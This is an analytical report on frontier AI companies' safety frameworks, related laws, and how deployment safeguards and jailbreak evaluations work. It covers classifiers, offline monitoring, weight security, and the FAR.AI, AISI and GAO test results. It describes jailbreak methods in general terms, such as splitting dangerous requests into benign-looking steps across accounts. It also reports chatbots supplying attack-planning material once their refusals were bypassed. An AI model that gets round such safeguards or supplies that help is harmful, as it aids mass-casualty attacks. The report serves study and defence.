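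Anthropic has revised its rules more often. On May 14, 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, it narrowed the set of insiders that its stronger security standard had to protect against. It published version 3.0 of the policy in February 2026, version 3.1 in April, version 3.3 in May and version 3.4 in July.

Some revisions change the thresholds themselves. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for help with novel biological and chemical weapons, and changes to how the company governs and reviews these reports. A new threshold may well be better than the old one, particularly where Anthropic had found the old one hard to test. But the meaning of a statement such as "the model has not crossed the threshold" can then change within a year, and readers have to compare editions to notice.

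### How Anthropic dropped its pause pledge

Anthropic's policy of May 2025 allowed the company to deploy or store a model that had crossed a threshold only if the required safeguards were in place. If the company could not install them immediately, it had to act promptly to reduce the risk to an acceptable level until then. The policy also provided for pausing training if security was not ready. This was close to the if-then commitment Karnofsky described.

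Version 3.0 ended the unconditional pledge to pause. Anthropic now separates what it will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and places many of the stricter measures in the second group. In an appendix on competitors, it still promises to delay a highly dangerous model if it is ahead of its rivals, but the promise lapses if the company no longer believes it has a significant lead.

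Anthropic gave several reasons. Ambiguous test results near its thresholds had made it hard to convince others that the danger was real. Governments had been slow to regulate, and US politics had turned against regulation. Anthropic had also come to believe it could not meet the highest security standards alone, because protecting a model from the most capable states would probably require government help.

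These reasons rest on the argument that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace. The careful developer would also lose access to the most advanced models for its safety research and have less influence over policy. Its pause might then leave the world more dangerous than if it had continued.

Chris Painter of METR saw the change as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were falling behind the models' capabilities. He also warned of a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger can grow gradually with no clear threshold that forces anyone to decide whether to stop.

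Anthropic's argument has some force if a pause would let a less careful company take the lead, but every leading developer can make the same argument about the others. The new promise also stops applying in a close race, when commercial pressure to release is likely to be greatest and a binding rule would matter most. The old pledge was supposed to influence rivals and lawmakers partly because keeping it required sacrifice. Karnofsky had expected that voluntary promises would not survive large commercial opportunities, and the old pledge lasted less than two and a half years.

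Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports and a roadmap of safety goals in place of the old requirements. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists one goal as building an internal system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its public bounty programme combined. The company set a deadline of January 2027, gave itself moderate odds of success and finished in October 2026. However, missing a roadmap goal does not stop a release, whereas a missing safeguard was supposed to under the old policy.

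Anthropic can still choose to wait, as it did when it delayed training its next model. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that the company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January 2027. Anthropic chose this delay without a flag, so the delay does not show what the company would do if a flag came at a bad time.

### Scores for promises and for conduct

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded the policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and how it governs that process. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored only 52 percent.

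The low ceiling suggests that the whole industry lacks some practices, such as stating in numbers how much risk it will accept. The comparison with aviation and nuclear power is demanding, since those industries have had decades of accidents and regulation to learn from. The scores also measure only documents, so they can miss cases where a company acts carefully despite a thin policy or ignores an excellent one.

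There is less evidence on what companies do. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used public disclosures to score 16 companies on eight promises that leading developers made to the US government in 2023. The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

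A company with a zero here may still have protected its weights, since firms have good reasons to keep security details private. Most of the promises also weren't limited to what a company would do after a flag. The study therefore can't show how often companies follow their frameworks after a model crosses a threshold, but it does show that many made public promises without giving the public a way to check them.

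On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements giving four outside assessors more access: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of a pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give evaluators the same access as employees.

Apollo plans to have six people working inside OpenAI for four months and to publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish information it learns only from talking to employees if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. The first assessments focus on models during training and internal use, so they will not directly test whether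 OpenAI follows its release rules.

### What the law adds

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious safety incidents to the state. A developer can change its framework but must publish any significant change and the reasons for it within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

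The law makes a company's promises enforceable but mostly leaves their content to the company. If a developer promises to release a flagged model only after a red team has failed to break its safeguards for four weeks, and then releases it after two, the developer has broken the law even if the model turns out to be safe. Another developer that promises only "appropriate" safeguards may comply even if it releases a more dangerous model with a weak filter. This kind of duty can therefore reward vague promises, because exact ones are easier to break.

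OpenAI designates its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, as its framework under the California law. The document commits OpenAI not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels, and to record why it considers the risk acceptable and what could change that judgment. It also states that the company has raised precautionary flags. Its threshold for severe harm is lower than the Preparedness Framework's, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

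The newer document is less strict in other respects. Its most dangerous tiers for weapons and cyberattacks match the Preparedness Framework's Critical thresholds almost word for word, but its risk tables do not include the instruction to halt development. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. If another dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex arose, California might therefore have to decide which of the two documents OpenAI was legally bound to follow.

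New York came closer to setting a level of safety. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, regardless of the developer's own policy. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

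The European Union goes further than either state. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms to the public. A voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to comply. A company that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to define levels of risk in advance, decide whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, and not continue developing or offering the model if it isn't. Meta refused to sign the code but must still comply with the Act.

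Even in Europe, the company proposes what level of risk is acceptable, but a regulator can disagree. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, test a model, order further safeguards, and restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

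## How safeguards on a flagged model work

When a developer runs a model on its own servers, every request and answer passes through systems it controls. After a flag, the developer can add checks at several points in that process. It also has to keep anyone from stealing the weights, because a thief could run the model without these checks.

### A dangerous request to a hosted model

Suppose a man with a biology degree but no experience with viruses asks a hosted model to help him make a dangerous virus. The defences in this example combine measures from several developers.

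He first has to open an account. Some developers block users in countries under international sanctions, and a developer can also ask for proof of identity. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), users can get around location checks by disguising where they are, and sanctions lists don't perfectly match the real threats. He has no criminal record and lives in a country that isn't under sanctions, so he passes.

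Suppose a user asks the model how to grow a virus, and a classifier blocks the request. The user then splits the question into small steps that look like ordinary biology and sends them from two accounts. A classifier that reads one message at a time can easily miss this.

The model may still refuse, because its developer has trained it on examples of good refusals and rewarded it for answers that people prefer. But the Frontier Model Forum warns that this training changes the model's behavior without removing knowledge from the model. The man finds a jailbreak online that disguises his request, and the model begins to answer.

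Another classifier checks the answer. It can catch requests that the first classifier missed, because the man can disguise his question but the answer has to contain the information he needs. It is less likely to catch an answer that reads like routine laboratory advice.

If an answer gets through, the developer may still discover it later. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes "offline" monitors that review conversations afterwards. They can be more powerful than the live classifiers because no user is waiting for a reply. They can't take back an answer, but Anthropic expects a novice to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so catching the novice after the first few could still be enough to stop them.

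The developer can ban users who misuse the model. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says OpenAI finds such users through automated scans and human reviewers with expertise in biological threats, and may report extreme cases to the police. OpenAI also tries to stop banned users from returning under another name. The Frontier Model Forum notes that it is hard to define suspicious behaviour without intruding on users' privacy or flagging legitimate research.

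The last step is to repair the weakness. Developers learn about jailbreaks from their own monitoring and from people they pay to find them. Anthropic offers between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak and hires firms to watch public forums and black markets. OpenAI gave the UK government's AI Security Institute access to prototypes of its safeguards and to the reasoning of its monitoring models, to help the institute find weaknesses more efficiently.

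Anthropic repairs a classifier by having a language model write many variations on the jailbreak, then training a new classifier on them. Training takes 30 to 40 minutes and testing another hour or two, but deploying the new classifier can take days. Anthropic expects to fix many weaknesses within 1 to 10 days, though a more fundamental one could take months. The man can keep using his jailbreak until the fix is deployed, unless the developer bans him first.

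Layered safeguards are most useful when they fail for different reasons. Suppose refusal training and the classifier that screens answers each miss 10 percent of dangerous requests. Only 1 percent get past both if the failures are independent, but 10 percent do if both miss the same requests. The classifiers are often language models too, so they likely share some failures with the model they screen.

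### How developers build the classifiers

Anthropic calls its version Constitutional Classifiers. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that the company's staff first wrote a "constitution" that sorts uses of the model into three groups: prohibited, clearly acceptable, and potentially acceptable but relevant to making a weapon. They used it to generate artificial requests and answers of each kind, then trained language models on these examples to block the harmful ones. Anthropic can therefore produce training data without waiting for real attacks, but the quality of the constitution and the examples limits how well the classifier can work.

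OpenAI checks conversations with ChatGPT agent in two stages. A fast classifier first decides whether the content concerns biology. If it does, a slower reasoning model decides what kind of biology it is. OpenAI prohibits any help with weaponisation. Ordinary users can get general scientific explanations, but not detailed help with "high-risk dual-use" work, such as modifying a virus, which could help make either a vaccine or a weapon. The system checks the user's messages, the model's use of outside tools and the final answer.

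The two-stage design saves computing, because the slower model doesn't have to read conversations about cooking or tax. But the system blocks dangerous content only if both stages recognise it, so their recall rates multiply. In OpenAI's tests, the first stage caught 96 percent of biology content and the second caught about 84 percent of the dangerous content it read. Together that would be

0.96 × 0.84 ≈ 0.81,

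or about 81 percent. This is only a rough guide, because OpenAI used different test material for each stage. The second test deliberately included borderline cases and jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version.

### Which measures developers use

*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey of current practice published by the research organisation GovAI in August 2026, covers five kinds of measure. Two change the model itself, by filtering its training data or by training it further afterwards, for example to refuse harmful requests. Another two, monitoring and access control, apply once people are using the model. The fifth is testing before release, which GovAI includes because the results help developers design the other safeguards and set the conditions for release.

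The Frontier Model Forum recorded in July 2025 how widely its member companies' safety frameworks mentioned particular measures against biological misuse:

| Status in July 2025 | Measures |
|---|---|
| In every member's framework | Training the model to refuse; automated monitoring of requests and answers |
| In some members' frameworks | Filtering training data; custom-trained classifiers; reviewing a user's behaviour over time; releasing a model in stages; blocking users in sanctioned countries |
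| Experimental or proposed | Verifying users' identity; limiting some abilities to verified researchers; secretly slowing or degrading answers to suspicious users |

A company's framework may leave out measures the company uses, or include some that it carries out badly. The table is also more than a year old, and some of the experimental measures were already coming into use when the Forum published it. Anthropic and OpenAI were both setting up special access for vetted researchers that summer.

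*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) ranks filtering the training data among the most durable defences, but a developer has to do it before the model exists. A developer that has just flagged a finished model therefore has to rely mostly on the other measures.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic began preparing stronger protections before it had flagged a model. Its previous leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the threshold for biological and other mass-casualty weapons to need only the company's ordinary protections. But the model had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons, and Anthropic decided to put the stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), on its next top model whether or not tests showed that it needed them.

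Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some tests. It was stronger on tasks about acquiring viruses and better at using tools, and its behaviour in sessions with expert testers was more worrying. Some outside testers told Anthropic that it was qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model from the same generation, improved less and did not come close to the threshold. According to Obsolete, Jared Kaplan also told TIME that in internal tests Opus 4 had been better than earlier models at advising novices on biological weapons.

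Because the flag was precautionary, Anthropic kept testing after the release in May 2025 and reserved the right to remove the new protections if they proved unnecessary. Meanwhile, it switched on the classifiers, offline monitoring and bounty programme, and tightened the security of the weights.

Anthropic's policy required safeguards "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. In its safeguards report, the company interprets this as requiring significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm. It rejects the stricter reading that it must block every path completely, and argues that nobody could yet measure the risk well enough to set a numerical target. This is a reasonable reading of a vague rule, but Anthropic wrote the rule, interpreted it and decided that it had complied.

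The interpretation also determined which threats the safeguards would address. Anthropic focused on universal jailbreaks because it expected an attacker to need reliable help over a long period. It did not aim to stop jailbreaks that work only on particular questions, or to hide single facts that are easy to find elsewhere. Its classifiers at first covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. The new safeguards did not address cyberattacks.

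The safeguards rely heavily on the assumption that an attacker needs help for weeks or months. Anthropic expected that the public could find a highly effective universal jailbreak on at most one day in five to ten. Over a six-month project, that could still mean 18 to 36 days of access. An attacker who can save up his questions might get most of what he needs on those days. The interruptions would be much more damaging if he kept running into new problems in the laboratory.

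Anthropic acknowledges that a user might get a useful plan quickly and then carry it out without the model. It considers this less likely, and points out that jailbreaks often make a model's answers worse. Its classifiers are also meant to block such short requests, but the company is less confident in its protection against them.

### ChatGPT agent

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a model that could browse the web, run code and do multi-step research. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in biology and chemistry, and the test results were mixed.

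OpenAI gave a version of the model without safeguards published laboratory procedures that contained errors and asked it to correct them. It scored higher than OpenAI's earlier models but below the typical expert's 42 percent. On a multiple-choice test of practical knowledge that scientists rarely write down, every model OpenAI tested scored above 63 percent, the threshold for the top fifth of PhD-level experts, but none reached the 80 percent that experts achieved by consensus.

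SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found the clearest improvement. It chose ten very difficult biology questions that require a thorough search of the scientific literature. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 had averaged 1.5. SecureBio's testers thought this ability to find and combine obscure sources would be especially useful to someone with bad intentions. But ChatGPT agent also failed on a set of virology questions that o3 usually got wrong.

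OpenAI also asked seven experts to spend three to five hours each with the model without its safeguards. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. A beginner would still need practical skills and judgment, and some of the model's mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back months.

OpenAI justified the flag by saying that its earlier models had already been close to the threshold. Each new model had improved only a little, but together the improvements could cross it. This reasoning avoids a weakness of comparing each model only with the previous one, which could let a developer approve many small improvements without noticing the total change. Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee who thought releasing the model without strong safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible."

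OpenAI's threshold covers only novices, but it also designed its safeguards to keep experts from getting help with making or modifying known biological threats. It trained the model to refuse all help with weaponisation and to give only general answers on high-risk dual-use topics. It then ran the two-stage monitor on all the product's traffic, and set up account bans and a process for fixing jailbreaks.

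OpenAI made a bolder claim than Anthropic had made for Opus 4, writing that with the safeguards in place, "users cannot cause severe harm via the pathways described in our threat model." The monitor alone could not justify this claim, since it missed about 16 percent of the dangerous content in its hardest test. The claim depends on the other layers stopping what the monitor misses, and on OpenAI catching persistent users in time. *ChatGPT Agent*, an outside review of the launch, calls the defences moderately robust and warns that sophisticated users may do better than OpenAI's tests suggest.

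### Keeping the weights from thieves

Anthropic introduced more than 100 new security controls for ASL-3. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access is temporary. Company computers run only approved software. Changes to the most sensitive code require extra review. When Anthropic published its account, 5.2 percent of its employees worked on security or related tasks.

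The most unusual control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If the weights have size S and the limit is R, copying them out takes at least

T = S / R.

A one-terabyte file takes a little over two hours to copy at one gigabit per second, but about three months at one megabit per second. A low limit on transfer speed therefore gives the security team time to notice a theft, even after a thief has broken into the system. In May 2025, Anthropic described its limits as preliminary and was still working towards a rate low enough to make an undetected theft very difficult.

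ASL-3 security is meant to stop criminal hackers, terrorist groups, corporate spies, most other attackers outside government, and state hackers who attack many targets at once with known methods. It does not cover state hackers who target Anthropic specifically, or the roughly ten non-state groups that Anthropic thinks have comparable resources. The policy excludes them on the grounds that the model should not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. That may be true of a state with its own weapons scientists, but a state that stole the weights could leak them or pass them to a group that does need the help. Anthropic considered theft followed by wide distribution and judged it unlikely.

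The standard also excludes "sophisticated" insiders, whom Anthropic defines as employees who have standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Before the revision of May 14, 2025, the standard explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new wording excludes the employees best placed to steal the weights. The two-person rule still makes theft harder for them, but Anthropic did not have to show that it could stop them.

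OpenAI's published commitments for ChatGPT agent are harder to assess. The system card mentions additional controls to stop bad actors from obtaining the helpful-only version, which would be especially valuable to a thief. The review *ChatGPT Agent* criticizes OpenAI for not saying whether it had the security controls its framework requires for a High model. It also argues that the standard is so vague that outsiders could hardly disprove a claim to meet it.

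### What safeguards cost and who gets an exemption

On OpenAI's test of difficult biology conversations, about 35 percent of the content that the second-stage monitor identified as dangerous was harmless. OpenAI accepted this to catch as much dangerous content as possible. The share could be higher in ordinary use, where far fewer conversations are dangerous, or lower, because ordinary questions are easier to classify than the borderline cases OpenAI chose. The figure does not measure how many scientists the monitor has turned away or how much their work has suffered.

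Repairing a classifier can make it block more harmless questions. When Anthropic tested training a classifier on variations of known jailbreaks, the share of harmless questions it blocked in one advanced biology set rose from 17.9 to 21.5 percent. These questions are much closer to the blocked subject than most users' questions are, so the result is weak evidence about the average user. Anthropic thought that adding more harmless biology to the training data could probably reduce the effect.

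Classifiers also need extra computing power, which Anthropic describes as "moderate", and can delay answers. For Opus 4, Anthropic used smaller classifiers than in its large public tests and aimed for fewer false alarms. Both choices make the model cheaper or more pleasant to use, but Anthropic acknowledges that they could also make it easier to jailbreak.

Exemptions can make safeguards hinder researchers less. Anthropic lets some organisations use the model without certain classifiers if they have an established relationship with it and pass checks on their legitimacy, security and past conduct. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, it was building a similar programme for work such as biodefence. Approved users would get detailed answers on dual-use biology, but the system would still block help with weaponisation.

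Attackers could also exploit an exemption by posing as a legitimate laboratory or stealing an approved customer's access key. Anthropic monitors exempt accounts and pays outside firms to look for stolen keys, and it can switch the classifiers back on if it suspects misuse. It also thinks exemptions can help security, because a scientist who can get permission has less reason to look for a jailbreak.

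## How well the safeguards hold under testing

A developer that has put safeguards on a flagged model needs a safeguard evaluation to learn whether they would stop a determined attacker.

### What a safeguard evaluation measures

The refusal rate is the easiest thing to measure, but a user who is refused can reword the request and try again. A safeguard that blocks 99 percent of attempts may therefore only delay a persistent user.

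Testers measure how much effort it takes to break the safeguards, usually as the hours a skilled person needs or the cost of an automated search for a weakness. The tester's skill matters as much as the time. Work that takes a specialist seven hours could take a beginner several months, and some beginners would never succeed.

Testers also record whether an attack works only on a single question or is a universal jailbreak. Even a universal jailbreak may not restore the model's full ability. To find out how much it restores, testers can compare how people do on the same task with different kinds of help. Suppose people with only the internet score B, people with the pre-mitigation model score P, and people with the jailbroken model score J. The share of the model's help that survives the safeguards is

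(J − B) / (P − B).

In an invented example, the scores are 20 for the internet, 60 for the pre-mitigation model and 30 for the jailbroken one. The testers have broken the safeguards, but they have recovered only 10 of the 40 points of extra help that worried the developer, or 25 percent. Calculating this share requires results from both versions of the model, and developers have often published results for only one.

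### Results from developers and from FAR.AI

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections for "static" and "multiturn" jailbreak tests. A static test replays a fixed collection of attacks, while a multiturn test spreads the attack over a conversation. Static tests make it easy to compare models. But a developer can train a model to resist the attacks in the collection, so a good score is weak evidence that the model will resist new ones.

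OpenAI's newest results suggest that a new model can be easier to jailbreak than the last one. In November 2026 the company released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and placed both at its Critical level for cybersecurity and its High level for biology and chemistry. OpenAI saw "regressions in jailbreak resistance" in both models and adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse, according to passages quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. thezvi thinks this solved only part of the problem.

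Classifier results depend heavily on the test material. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic added a cybersecurity classifier to its Claude Fable 5 model after outsiders found a jailbreak. According to F5's *Adversarial Tales*, Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks that technique in more than 99 percent of tests. OpenAI's slower biology monitor for ChatGPT agent caught about 84 percent of dangerous content. These figures don't show that Anthropic's classifier is better, because its tests covered a single known technique, while OpenAI chose difficult material.

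A comparison is fairer when one tester uses the same set of attacks on every model. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, tested four leading models this way and published the results in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026). It ran 1,500 attacks against each model, all of which combined publicly documented techniques. A program assembled 1,000 of them at random, and experts guided the design of the other 500. The harmful requests covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons as well as cyberattacks. FAR.AI counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three-quarters of the requests in one of these areas.

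| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | More than $14,200 |

Most of the successful attacks came from the expert-guided group, but random attacks alone produced 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok and 18 for Gemini. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports a cost of $24 in Grok's weakest area.

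If none of n independent attacks succeeds, we can be 95 percent confident that the true success rate for attacks of that kind is below roughly 3/n, or 0.3 percent for the 1,000 random attacks. This limit applies only to attacks drawn in the same way from the same techniques, and an attacker can invent others. FAR.AI describes its set of attacks as basic and warns that meeting its published minimum standard for safeguards does not make a model secure.

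*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, an AI Frontiers article co-written by one of the researchers behind the July results, mentions another way into one of the two models, a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. The FAR.AI comparison is still good evidence that some developers protect their models far better than others, but it does little to show that the best-protected models are secure.

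### Hours of expert work

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) times its own experts to measure how much effort it takes to break a model's safeguards. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), by the leader of the institute's red team, reports several of the results. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Indian Express) gives a later figure.

| What the experts attacked | Approximate time to break it |
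|---|---|
| Some leading models, at the start of a six-month period | 10 minutes |
| Their successors, at the end of it | 7 hours |
| One model, requests about biological misuse | 5 hours |
| The same model, other harmful requests | 10 minutes |
| The newest ChatGPT in spring 2026, requests for hacking help | 6 hours |

Going from 10 minutes to 7 hours is a 42-fold increase, in line with the 40-fold difference in the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute limits the 40-fold claim to the models with the strongest safeguards and to certain kinds of malicious request. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* notes that the institute also found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested.

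In AISI's data, general capability explained only about 10 percent of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks. The institute attributes resistance mostly to the effort and money that companies put into their defences. This supports the idea that a flag can lead to better protection, because flags are one reason companies make that effort. Jailbreaking the same model took 5 hours for biology requests and 10 minutes for other requests, which also supports the idea, since developers had built their strongest safeguards for biology.

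The five rows cover different models and different kinds of request, so they don't form a trend, and the fall from 7 hours in 2025 to 6 in 2026 does not mean that progress has stalled. AISI's experts also have advantages that most attackers lack, including the inside access OpenAI has given them to its safeguards, so an equally skilled outsider might need longer. But AISI announced in February 2026 that it had automated the search for universal jailbreaks, and that its method worked against the best-defended systems. Hours of expert labour may therefore overstate how hard a model is to break when a program can do the searching.

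### Finding a weakness and repairing it

A safeguard evaluation can directly improve safety if the developer fixes the weaknesses that testers find. A good record of these fixes would include when each weakness was found, when it was fixed, and what happened when the same testers tried again.

*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio of several versions built on the same underlying model. One had all its production safeguards, one had its biological classifiers switched off but kept its refusal training, and one had no biological safeguards.

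SecureBio got access on October 26 and reported its first findings four days later. The version without classifiers rarely refused requests for help evading biosecurity screening, although earlier OpenAI models without classifiers had refused them. SecureBio received updated versions on November 6, and the repaired model refused every request in the set even with the classifiers off. SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13, and OpenAI released the model on November 17.

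The versions with full safeguards refused these requests throughout, so ordinary users would probably not have noticed the weakness. But anyone who got past the classifiers would have met almost no resistance from the model itself. Testing only the finished product would have missed this. The retest is less informative than the original finding because OpenAI knew by then which kind of request had failed, and a model can learn to refuse that kind while remaining weak on others.

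Government testers have also found weaknesses that developers then repaired, though fewer details of these cases are public. Davies told The New York Times, in the article that The Indian Express republished, that companies try to fix the problems AISI finds and then report back, but he gave no repair times. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had early access to ChatGPT agent in 2025, but it found two new flaws in the version OpenAI had already released. According to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's own account, an attacker could sometimes have used these flaws to take over a user's session and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI's demonstration worked about half the time.

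OpenAI fixed both flaws impressively quickly, within one business day, but they were partly conventional software flaws, which a programmer can often correct directly. Teaching a model or classifier to recognise a new kind of disguised request tends to take longer and be less certain to work.

The repair of Claude Fable 5 was slower and far more disruptive. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered a suspension of access after Amazon researchers got the model to identify some known software flaws and, in one case, to write code exploiting one (F5, 2026). Anthropic objected that every deployed model has narrow jailbreaks like this. The government lifted the order after 18 days, and the model returned with the new classifier, which also flags some legitimate programming requests.

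### The GAO's covert test

On November 18, 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's investigative agency, published a test of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Its investigators had used the chatbots that spring without telling the developers, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. They randomly assigned two chatbots to plan a bombing meant to kill many people and two to plan an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic damage. All four refused at first, but the investigators got past the safeguards each time. Within 12 hours, each chatbot had supplied material for a plan GAO considered largely viable.

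The investigators put the plans together from the chatbots' answers, outside sources and their own experience, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. They then checked the plans through research, expert advice and site visits. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reports that some of the material was wrong, including maps and the date of an event.

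Anthropic objected that GAO had not measured what the investigators could have done without AI. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* quotes GAO's view that the details "were not novel" but that the chatbots had turned weeks or months of planning into hours. GAO did not run a comparison that could confirm the time saved, and told Anthropic that this was outside the scope of its work. The claim of faster planning may well be right, but it rests on the judgment of experienced investigators, and the test doesn't establish it.

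GAO also agreed that its one test per chatbot was too few to rank the four companies or produce statistically significant results. The small sample matters little for its main finding, because a single success is enough to show that a user can get past a safeguard.

OpenAI's response shows that a refusal rate can be a poor measure of how well safeguards work. The company reviewed 325 answers from the test and found that three, less than 1 percent, fell short of its policies. GAO still got information that it judged usable for an attack. A patient user can combine a few bad answers with many harmless ones, and a test that scores each answer separately would not count the harmless ones as failures.

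The companies' monitoring did not stop the investigators either. IBTimes UK reports that one company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended. Two other companies removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO could not determine whether this was a safety measure or an error.

#### Bomb plans and the capabilities companies had flagged

The chatbots in GAO's test ran on Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock*. Anthropic and OpenAI had both flagged models from these generations for their possible help with biological and similar weapons, but those flags don't cover conventional explosives. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still assesses dangerous capabilities in only three categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Hacking the grid would fall under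 cybersecurity, but the plans in GAO's test were for physical attacks.

GAO therefore tested mainly the general refusal training and account monitoring that apply to all kinds of misuse. It did not test the special classifiers that Anthropic and OpenAI had added for biology, so its results don't show that those classifiers fail. The results are close to what one would expect from AISI's figures, since AISI's experts needed only minutes to get harmful requests answered outside the specially protected area.

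The result shows that a company that ties its strongest safeguards to flagged dangers can leave other deadly ones with much weaker protection. One reason to concentrate on the flagged dangers is that an engineered disease could kill far more people than a bomb. Another is that a filter strict enough to stop every bomb-related question would also obstruct engineers and chemistry students. But far more people can build a bomb than produce a virus, and a large bombing could kill more than 50 people, which OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework counts as severe harm.

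Newer models may do better. FAR.AI's attacks in July included requests about explosives, and Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted all of them. But to succeed, FAR.AI needed one technique that worked on most requests, while GAO's investigators needed only enough answers for one plan. OpenAI says its newer GPT-6 Astra refused the requests that had produced the three responses OpenAI found faulty, but nobody outside the company has verified this.

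GAO withheld its prompts from the public so that others could not copy them. Anthropic asked for more detail to reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. Without those details, a developer can improve its defences in general but can't confirm that it has fixed the weakness GAO used.

### Publishing results with and without safeguards

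GAO's investigators tested only the finished products, so they could not separate what the models were able to do from what the safeguards let through. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, FAR.AI, 2025) argues that companies should report test results from before and after safeguards are added, because the right response to a model depends on both results together.

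| | Refuses dangerous requests | Often complies with them |
|---|---|---|
| **Little dangerous capability** | Probably safe to release, even with open weights | May be safe now, but the developer needs better safeguards before building a stronger model |
| **Dangerous capability** | May be safe on the developer's own servers, if it protects the weights and restricts access | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

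To illustrate this, Bowen and colleagues tested four models already on the market. They had no access to pre-mitigation versions, so they estimated each model's knowledge with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that the models almost never refused. They had a language model turn such questions into more openly dangerous requests, kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe, and counted how often each model complied.

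OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70 to 75 percent of the multiple-choice knowledge questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with no more than 15 percent. A report on capability alone would not have shown this difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 55 percent on the knowledge questions and Gemini 1.5 Pro about 45 percent, and both complied about as rarely as o1.

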